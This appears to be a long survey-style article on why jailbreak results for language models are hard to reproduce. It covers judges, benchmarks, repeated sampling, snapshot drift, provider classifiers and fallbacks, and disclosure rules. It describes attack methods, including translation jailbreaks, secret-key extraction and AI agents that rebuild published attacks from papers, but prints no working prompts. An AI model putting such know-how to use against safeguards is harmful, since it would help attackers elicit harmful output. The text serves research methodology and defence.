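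Researchers commit the "surrogate fallacy" when they make claims about models they did not test, for example by attacking a small downloadable model and concluding that large commercial ones have the same weakness. The reviewers found this pitfall in 34 papers (47%), five of which discussed it. Authors were more open about a third problem, the use of AI-generated labels or verdicts that nobody had checked. Nine of the 15 papers with this problem discussed it.

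Evertz and colleagues tested how much leaving the model version unstated can affect results by repeating an earlier study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts. They ran the method on three OpenAI snapshots that a reader might reasonably have chosen, two of GPT-4 and one of the later GPT-4.1. The method caught 82% of hateful posts with the oldest snapshot, 41% with the next and 62% with GPT-4.1. The oldest snapshot classed one abusive post as hate, but GPT-4.1 classed it as merely toxic because the post did not incite violence or hatred.

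A second experiment tested resistance to attack. The team gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks.

| OpenAI model | Share of attempts that extracted the key, by snapshot, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
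| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The same attacks succeeded 5% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16% of the time against a newer one. Two teams could therefore have reported different rates and both been right, and readers cannot assume that an update makes a model safer. Evertz and colleagues also call the differences between snapshots of the other models notable, but several are too small to support that. With 1,000 attempts per snapshot, chance alone could produce the gaps within GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the last two GPT-4o results differ by a single success.

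Results for downloadable models varied too. The success rate against Llama 2 7B ranged from 2% to 30%, depending on how heavily the model was compressed and which packaged version the team ran. All these tests involved guarding a secret rather than refusing harmful requests, so jailbreak results may vary more or less than this.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that authors state the exact model version, the access method and the access date. The date matters most for hosted models, because the provider can change their classifiers without changing the snapshot name.

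### What conferences require

Most of the calls for papers that Koch and colleagues reviewed, from ten security and privacy conferences between 2018 and 2026, contain no specific rule about disclosure. They nevertheless describe disclosure as a requirement at every major security conference. NDSS has for years asked authors who report a serious vulnerability to discuss their disclosure plans. The calls for PETS, a privacy conference, and ESORICS, a European security conference, never mentioned disclosure. IEEE Euro S&P called for responsible disclosure from 2022 to 2025 but dropped the wording from its shorter 2026 call.

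Most of the security papers in the study report disclosure anyway, so the practice seems to rest more on custom than on written rules. Researchers who come to jailbreaks from another field may not know the custom. Where a rule exists, it often refers only to "vulnerabilities", so authors who do not consider a jailbreak a vulnerability could conclude that the rule does not apply to them.

Conferences have been stricter about ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. In 2025 it became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. The requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues, citing another source, report that over 20% of submissions in the first round were rejected, mainly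 because they lacked ethics sections.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the rule was worthwhile. Supporters argued that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to their work, so a voluntary section would miss those papers. However, one conference chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers described copying the section from other papers or having a language model write it. The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

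Happe and Cito compared the rules of six security conferences and found that by 2026 IEEE S&P also required an ethics section. All six reserve the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules. Four mention coordinated disclosure, but they only encourage it or say it applies in certain cases. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will reduce harm much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing risks without addressing them. They want researchers to report safeguard bypasses to the model's provider, as they would report a software flaw to its vendor.

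The new rules will also make later surveys harder to interpret. Hantke and colleagues ended their keyword count at 2024 because ethics sections became compulsory at USENIX Security in 2025. A survey of papers from 2026 might well find more disclosure statements even if researchers contacted providers no more often than before.

Three of the four leading conferences have research ethics committees, which examine papers that reviewers flag and advise the chairs. Because the committees see a paper only after the researchers have done the work, they can ask authors to make an overdue disclosure but cannot undo harm from the experiment. Their standards also vary, and one interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX tells authors to address ethical questions before they begin the research.

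### When sharing conflicts with limiting harm

USENIX Security introduced rules on sharing materials alongside its stricter ethics rules. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), USENIX told authors for the 2025 conference to make their results publicly available or explain why they could not. According to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, the firmer 2026 policy required authors to share their datasets, scripts and source code publicly and permanently, and the conference would reject a noncompliant paper even after accepting it.

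USENIX required every final paper to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. In the ethics appendix, authors had to analyse how the work affected the people and organisations with a stake in it, or justify using a different approach. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors also had to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical.

These two duties conflict in a jailbreak paper because both apply to the working attack. USENIX allows for such conflicts by accepting ethical concerns as a reason not to share something. Its example is a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the vendor has not yet had a chance to fix. Authors must still share everything else, and the conference rejects papers whose authors withhold materials without a satisfactory reason. By analogy, researchers could probably withhold their jailbreak prompts but would have to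 release the judge's instructions and the code that calculated the success rate.

The zero-day example does not settle what authors should do once the provider has blocked the jailbreak. They then have a weaker case for secrecy, but the same prompts may still work on another company's model. USENIX requires permanent sharing, so authors who release the prompts and later discover this cannot withdraw them without breaking the rule.

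For the 2026 conference, USENIX required authors to make their materials available to reviewers or explain in the open science appendix why they could not. Reviewers can then check an attack before the public sees it, but a reviewer may work for the company whose model the authors attacked. Lent and colleagues discuss a similar dilemma from software security, in which a reviewer learns from an anonymous manuscript that their employer's product has a severe flaw. Telling the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of review.

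Authors can spare the reviewer this choice by telling the provider before they submit. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and stating in the paper that this happened. But the provider may then block the attack before the reviewers can test it, as in the invented case. To satisfy both duties, the authors would need either the provider to keep an unpatched copy available to the reviewers or an independent tester to confirm the result before they send the report.

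Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted a checklist instead of a free-form ethics section, and mentioned the one used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Under the 2024 version, authors did not have to release code but were asked for some reasonable way to reproduce the results. For closed models, access could be limited, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers had some path to reproducing or verifying the findings. A jailbreak paper could meet that standard if its authors gave the prompts in confidence to researchers who asked, but only while the provider still offers the model version that they attacked.

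## Experiments that rerun published jailbreaks

Researchers first reran published jailbreaks to check surprising claims, and later to compare attacks under the same rules. In 2026 one team had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from their papers. Most of the rebuilt attacks came close to the published success rates, even when the agents had no access to the original code.

### A translation jailbreak that produced empty answers

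In 2023 Yong and colleagues reported that a jailbreak based on translation succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Their paper showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to repeat the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), they read the answers in full and found them generally vacuous or incoherent. The answers about explosives contained nothing a reader could act on. Several other jailbreaks with high claimed success rates also performed worse than they had expected.

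Yong and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, while Souly and colleagues asked whether the answer would help an attacker. The 43% may therefore be an accurate rate of non-refusals. The rerun does not show whether it is, because Souly and colleagues described the answers without reporting their own success rate.

Souly and colleagues measured how far automated judges depart from human opinion. Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers obtained from four models with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human raters, with a correlation of −0.39. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the overstatement to jailbreaks' tendency to make a model less capable as well as less guarded.

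Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with written scoring instructions. It records whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

For example, if an answer is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5 and averaged to give a score of 0.625. These scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human scores, and the two rankings of jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85.

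Researchers who use the same judge can still report different numbers. If every answer scored 0.4, a researcher who averages the scores would report 40%, but one who counts only scores above 0.5 as successes would report 0%.

### Shared prompts and common rules

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote in *JailbreakBench* that outsiders could not reproduce many jailbreak papers because their authors had withheld the prompts, kept the code closed or relied on hosted models that kept changing. Chao's team set up a public collection of working jailbreak prompts, each stored with the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the attack settings. They shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing the collection.

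The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which test whether a defence refuses everything on a subject. Its software fixes the system prompt, sets the temperature to zero and identifies hosted models by snapshot. By default it stops each answer after 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the judge evaluates only the opening of a long answer.

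To choose the judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and answers. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The team added 100 harmless examples and tested six candidate judges on the whole set. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each matched the experts' labels more than 90% of the time, while a rule-based judge matched them 56% of the time. The team chose Llama 3 because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4. They also barred people who submit attacks from using that judge to develop them, since an attack could otherwise be tuned to score well with it.

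The benchmark also included a small test of whether attacks transfer between models. Chao and colleagues sent GPT-4 strings of text that an automated search had produced and that worked against Vicuna, a downloadable model. The strings succeeded on 4% of requests. Earlier reports had found higher success rates for the same search method, a difference the team attributed mainly to its own harder requests and stricter judge. In this test, success on Vicuna was a poor predictor of success on GPT-4, though strings optimised on other models might have transferred better.

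In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models under one protocol. They accessed four of the models as outside customers. The tests used 160 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge. Attacks that revise their prompts could generally do so up to 50 times per question. Average success rates ranged from 16% to 87%.

The team also asked each model the questions without any attack, and this baseline succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Four attacks had a lower average success rate than the baseline. The baseline varied even more by subject, from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI.

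A baseline this high casts doubt on the questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that some of them don't violate a provider's policy under any reasonable reading, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. It classifies one of the ten questions on political activities as a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven as borderline and two as harmless. An average over all 160 questions therefore combines answers that needed no attack with those the attack produced.

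Both benchmarks tested the same popular template from a public website, with very different results:

| Model | Success rate in Chao and colleagues | Success rate in Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 62% |

Llama 2's downloadable weights don't change, so the difference in its results must come from the questions, the judge or the settings. Those factors are unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 99% on GPT-3.5, so the teams probably tested different versions of it. Chao and colleagues name the snapshot they used and suspect that OpenAI had blocked the template. The model list in *JailbreakRadar* gives only the name gpt-3.5-turbo, which does not identify a snapshot.

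### How many tries and how many requests

An attack with a 5% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). This calculation applies only if every request is equally difficult, so readers need more information to convert between single-try and best-of-20 success rates. Suppose that half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. The average single-try rate is still 5%, but the best-of-20 rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44%. Authors can avoid this problem by publishing the outcome of every try.

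Some published comparisons have set a success rate based on many answers per request against one based on a single answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper allowed its own attack 392 answers per request but allowed the rival only one. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

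The same critique asked Llama 2 each of the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* 50 times, without any attack and at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is approximate, but repeated asking could account for much of the attack's apparent success.

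The number of answers allowed per request can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna. One scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and the other scored 32% with a single answer. With each limited to five answers, the first dropped to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first attack had also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

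*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the best results from two papers may not be comparable if one attack is more sensitive to its settings than the other. For example, one attack might succeed 80% of the time with ideal settings and 20% with ordinary ones, while another succeeds 70% of the time with either. A table of best results would rank the first attack higher, although most people would do better with the second.

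Attacks are hard to compare when they are tested on few requests. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 50 requests, its measured success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Another attack that succeeds on 25 of the 50 has an interval from about 37% to 63%, so the test is only weak evidence that the first works better. To reliably detect a true difference between 60% and 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 requests for each attack, or fewer if they use the same requests for both and compare the results request by request.

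Near-duplicate requests make a test less informative than a varied set of the same size. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 24 ask for instructions for making a bomb. Nguyen and colleagues used a selection of 50 without near-duplicates.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, wanted to shorten the delay between the publication of an attack and its inclusion in benchmarks. Until then, engineers had to read each paper and write a program for it by hand. The team divided this work among three AI models:

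- **The planner**, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and its appendices and writes a specification that covers the steps, the prompts and the default settings.
- **The coder**, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the specification into a program and tests whether it runs.
- **The auditor**, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and lists any deviations for the coder to correct.

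The coder and the auditor repeat their steps until the auditor finds no deviation or the process reaches a fixed limit. Building an attack took 28.2 minutes on average (range 3 to 96).

The team then ran each rebuilt attack with the original paper's requests, target model and, where feasible, judge. If a paper reported several experiments, they chose the one in its main results table that used the newest GPT model. When the original judge was unavailable or impractical, they used GPT-4o instead, including for all three attacks that humans had originally judged.

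The agents could read both the paper and the authors' code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and only the paper for the other eight. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the rebuilt attack's success rate and the published one. Fang and colleagues report the gaps for all 30 attacks together, and the averages for the two groups are calculated from their individual results.

| | All 30 attacks | 22 with the authors' code | 8 from the paper alone |
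|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | +0.26 | +2.0 | −4.5 |
| Mean absolute gap | 5.7 | about 6 | 5.2 |
| Range | −16 to +20 | −16 to +20 | −11.8 to +2 |
| Mean published success rate | 84% | 82% | 90% |

The mean gap of +0.26 makes the rebuilt attacks look closer to the published results than they were, because high and low results cancel out. Fourteen attacks scored above their published rate, fourteen scored below it and two matched it. The mean absolute gap is unaffected by direction, so it better shows how far off a typical result was.

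Even 5.7 points is a small gap, given how much success rates vary by chance. If an original test and its rerun each used 50 different requests, and the true success rate was 80% both times, chance alone would produce a mean absolute gap of about 6.4 points. The real tests differed in size and often shared requests, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 30 gaps could be due to chance alone.

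Similar success rates do not prove that the programs work the same way. Half of the published rates were 90% or higher, and a cruder attack might also score close to 100% against a weakly guarded model. Fang and colleagues therefore manually compared four of the programs with the original authors' code on eight criteria, such as the order of steps and the rule for stopping. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16.

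### Which papers the team chose and which results it corrected

Fang and colleagues included only papers on text attacks that do not need the model's weights and that reported results on AdvBench or on the requests from JailbreakBench. They do not say how many papers the agents tried and failed to rebuild, so the results show how closely the agents matched the attacks in the collection, but not what share of all jailbreak papers they could handle. Chu and colleagues put the number of known attacks at more than 200 in 2025.

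The rules for corrections also favoured higher scores. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent, Claude Code, looked for the cause and revised the program once. The team kept the revision unless it scored lower. This process shrank the mean gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the revisions, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

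Four other attacks exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points, and the procedure did not require anyone to correct the difference. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to more reliable retries. In that case the agents had built a stronger attack than the one in the paper. As a check on a published figure, a result 20 points too high is as inaccurate as one 20 points too low.

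The one-sided rule matters less for judging whether the agents can produce an effective attack. Even before the corrections, the rebuilt attacks were on average almost as successful as the originals.

### What withholding the code achieves

The eight attacks that the agents rebuilt from the paper alone scored an average of 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code scored 2 points above theirs. Missing code may explain some of this difference, but six of the eight also had published rates above 90%, which left them little room to score higher. The eight also included all three attacks for which GPT-4o replaced human judges.

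Code made a larger difference in a more direct test, in which Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code and once without it. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Without the code, the success rate fell by only about five points for two of the attacks, but from 100% to about 51% for the most complex one.

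This test probably overstates the value of code in general. The team picked some of the five attacks because they had exceeded their published success rates by the most when the agents had the code, so their results were likely to be worse without it. The eight attacks rebuilt from papers alone may understate the value of code because they were fairly simple. None needed more than 500 lines, while the attack that lost half its success rate needed 1,385.

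Withholding code therefore seems to offer some protection against complicated attacks but little against simple ones. It also makes the complicated ones harder to check. A reader who rebuilt the most complex attack without the code and got 51% might conclude that the published result was exaggerated, when the missing details had caused the difference.

The study provides less evidence about the effect of withholding prompts. The agents could copy any prompt printed in a paper, and the planner had instructions to search the appendices for them. An attack would be harder to rebuild from a paper that describes its method in general terms and prints no prompts, but none of the comparisons tests that case separately.

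The protection also depends on how capable the agents trying to rebuild the attack are. When the team replaced the planner with a weaker model, the most complex attack scored 46% instead of 100%, even though the agents had its code. The models in the main study date from late 2025, and better ones will probably fill in more of what a paper leaves out.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier by reducing the work needed to run known attacks. In their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, they present it as a tool for researchers and authorised testers, and say that they do not publish "operational attack recipes". But the system is designed to turn papers into working attacks, so others could use the same approach without observing these limits.

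### When judges disagree

A rerun that scores answers with the original judge repeats that judge's mistakes. To see how much the choice of judge affects the results, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small downloadable models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimated how risky each answer was. Finally, a language model, Qwen3 30B, scored the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions.

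| Test | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests to Llama 2, best of 100 tries | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they give an attacker nothing useful. The finding fits what Souly and colleagues saw in GPT-4's answers, though small models may handle rare languages much worse than GPT-4 did.

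The three judges differ in more than strictness. For another attack, the trained classifier found no successes, while the judge using the StrongREJECT instructions found a 37.3% success rate. The 2.7% for translation may not be correct, because Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT instructions against human ratings with a different model as the judge, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat that check with Qwen3.

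Judge errors can inflate the measured success rate when each request is tried many times, as the last row of the table shows. When Llama 2 was given each of the 50 plain requests once, no judge scored any answer as successful. After 100 tries per request, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but some of those answers were incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the success rate at about 42%.

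Repeated asking seems to draw some harmful answers from the model, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, it will report a success for 63% of requests where all 100 answers are failures (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be too lenient when only one of 100 answers has to pass.

JailbreakEval, a 2024 toolkit, makes it easier to try several judges and documents differences between ways of scoring jailbreaks. Choosing the best judge is difficult because a judge's accuracy depends on the answers used to check it. Souly and colleagues found that the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark came within 0.01 of human scores on average. Chao and colleagues found that the same classifier agreed with their experts only 78% of the time, partly because it flagged many of their harmless examples.

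A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which half the attacks on each model succeed and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46% on one model, where most of the judge's errors are missed successes, and 60% on the other, where most are failed attacks counted as successes. To prevent this, researchers would have to check the judge separately on each model and each type of attack.

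Judges agree more often on clear cases. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations and had the same three models score every answer from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges scored each of these 4 or 5. Their scores differed mostly between 1 and 2 for refusals, which does not affect the success rate.

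Owiredu-Ashley reports that individual judges deciding alone would have misclassified several other answers. Judges can also be unanimous and wrong, especially when they are the same models that produced the answers. The sample is also small. Four successes in 15 conversations give a rate of 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 52%.

Disputes about judges are easier to resolve than other disputes about jailbreaks because resolving them does not require a working attack. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the scores, the judges' reasoning, and conversation logs. If authors save the models' answers, another team can score them again years later, even if the hosted model no longer exists. Some answers may be too dangerous to publish, but authors can show them to a few trusted reviewers.

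### From a successful rerun to a product in use

A successful rerun under matched settings is good evidence that the method worked on that model and that its authors described it well enough for others to use. It is much weaker evidence about other models. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. On GPT-5.1, one of the newest models tested, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

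An attack's success on an older model did not predict its success on a newer one. One attack scored 86% on GPT-4o in the matched rerun but 0% on GPT-5.1. Another scored 91% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-5.1. OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 9%, but one attack succeeded against it 82% of the time.

These tests also leave out the app's own system prompt and perhaps some of its classifiers, and providers have since released newer models. Someone has to test a current product to find out whether it is vulnerable.

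## Observations of hosted models changing between experiments

Results from testing a hosted product apply to the product as it was on the day of the test. If a second team gets a lower success rate months later, the provider may have pointed the model name to a new version, added a classifier or routed some requests to another model. The second team may also have used different settings, bought access from a different company or seen random variation. The effects of these causes differ greatly in size, so measuring each one can help explain a failed reproduction.

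### New versions under an old name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the same tests on the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. They asked each question on its own, then again inside the most popular template from a website that collected ChatGPT jailbreaks.

| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
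|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

With 100 questions, chance could explain both changes in GPT-3.5, but not those in GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because OpenAI offered both snapshots at once. A tester who uses an alias cannot choose which snapshot to test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. This result alone does not show whether OpenAI had pointed the alias to a different snapshot or changed something else in the system.

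Some other results from 2023 led to claims that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, and the detailed results support them. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues kept only the code, the share instead rose from 52% to 70% between versions.

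In another test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also called almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "composite" scores 50% whatever its ability.

The same objection applies to jailbreaks. The fall from 78% to 31% shows that the June version answered fewer questions when they were placed in one template. It may still have been able to answer the rest, and a different template might have obtained those answers.

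### Safeguards added to a running service

A provider can also strengthen a service's defenses without releasing a new model. Barton-Cooper, one of the two researchers cited earlier on disclosure, saw signs of this in the Grok models. In autumn 2025, Grok 4 was among the models on which Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak worked most reliably. In a later test, the jailbreak succeeded on only 20 of 179 requests (11%), though the size of the drop is uncertain because the first trial was informal. The Grok models' visible reasoning often mentioned a new biology-risk flag just before a refusal. This suggests that the provider had added an instruction or a separate check, but an outsider can't tell which.

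New safeguards often cover only certain subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, measures robustness by how long the institute's testers need to break a model. They needed about five hours to break one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also compared two models released six months apart. The testers broke the older one in about ten minutes with an already public attack, and needed over seven hours to break the newer one.

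Davies attributes these gains mainly to targeted investment, including separate classifiers and extra training, and calls time a rough measure. Testers who know more attacks will need less time.

An attack's overall success rate can be misleading when safeguards differ between subjects. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests in every subject, and a fifth of the requests concern biology. If the provider then blocks all the biology requests, the overall success rate falls to 48%, even though the attack still succeeds on 60% of the other requests.

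Testers can separate the effect of blocking from the model's own resistance by recording which requests got no reply. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did this for three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree. The table shows the results for an attack in which another AI model keeps revising the prompt.

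| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate over all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success rate among answered prompts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

When the models answered, the first attack succeeded at almost the same rate on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 looks much more robust over all requests mostly because more of the attempts on it drew no reply. A second attack, which rewords the request once, succeeded on 3.1% of answered prompts for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Blocking cannot explain these differences, since the rates exclude unanswered prompts. The figures for Fable 5.1 are harder to compare with the others because Franco tested it months later with a different attacking model.

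### Requests answered by another model

Fable 5's fallback to older models affects even ordinary tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score for the service, including refusals and fallbacks. The share of fallbacks is probably higher in jailbreak tests, which consist of requests that the classifiers are meant to catch.

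How a tester counts flagged requests can considerably change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests and a classifier flags 40. The newer model answers the other 60 and gives 12 harmful answers. An older model answers the 40 flagged requests as a fallback and gives 4 harmful answers. The success rate is 20% (12 of 60) among requests the newer model answered, 12% (12 of 100) if every flagged request counts as a failed attack, and 16% (16 of 100) for the service with fallback switched on.

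A tester can tell these cases apart through the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response, with one field identifying it as a refusal and another naming the policy area. A program that saves only the text of each answer would lose this information.

According to Anthropic's help page, after a fallback the app stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the same safeguards may then trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. In an attack that builds up over 20 messages, a block at the fifth could mean that an older model answers the remaining 15. Since Artificial Analysis ran its tests, Anthropic has also changed the fallback model for biology requests to Opus 5.

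Suspension of the tester's account can also distort results. A script that counts every failure to answer as a refusal would record the suspension as a long series of successful defences, even though OpenAI's API returns a separate error code for suspensions.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Testers often set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the highest-scoring token at every step. The same request to the same model should then always get the same answer, but on most hosted services it does not. The difference arises in five steps:

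1. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up and gets 101.
2. A model adds long lists of numbers to calculate the score of each possible next token. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions.
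3. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at a busy time and a quiet one.
4. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one comes first.
5. The model chooses each later token in light of the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can diverge from that point.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding and parallel processing alone do not fully account for the fourth and fifth steps, as many people had thought. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user cannot choose the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced the problem to varying server load and noted that it also affects services that run on other kinds of chip. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible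 RL Training* (2025), written by developers of software for running models, likewise calls varying batch size the largest source of the problem.

The effect on wording can be large. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all the outputs match, but required about 34% more computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes numerical errors, but it needs more memory than the 16-bit formats in common use. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the batch size for each deployment, and reports that current serving systems still do not give reproducible output. Customers of hosted models usually cannot choose any of these remedies.

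*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that divergences were sparse and concentrated at a small number of token positions in thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with the random seed fixed.

A change in a model's answer matters for a jailbreak test if it changes the judge's verdict. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four small downloadable models. Each model received every request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. At temperature 0, the verdict changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed at least once for 12.6% to 23.6%.

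Some of these changes were only noise in the judge, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature zero. Requests for copyrighted text, where the harm of an answer is debatable, were the least stable, so Larsen's figures may overstate how unstable answers are on topics such as weapons. Large hosted models may also behave differently from small ones.

Even so, the figures help to interpret a failed reproduction. Suppose 24 of 200 test requests (12%) are each equally likely to succeed or fail. Chance would then rarely move the overall success rate by more than three or four percentage points between two runs, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a related effect of similar size, with success rates differing by at most one to three points depending on whether researchers ran certain downloadable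 models themselves or queried them through a hosting service. Variation this small cannot explain the fall from 60% to 2% in the invented case, but it could easily explain the gap between two attacks that score 60% and 58%.

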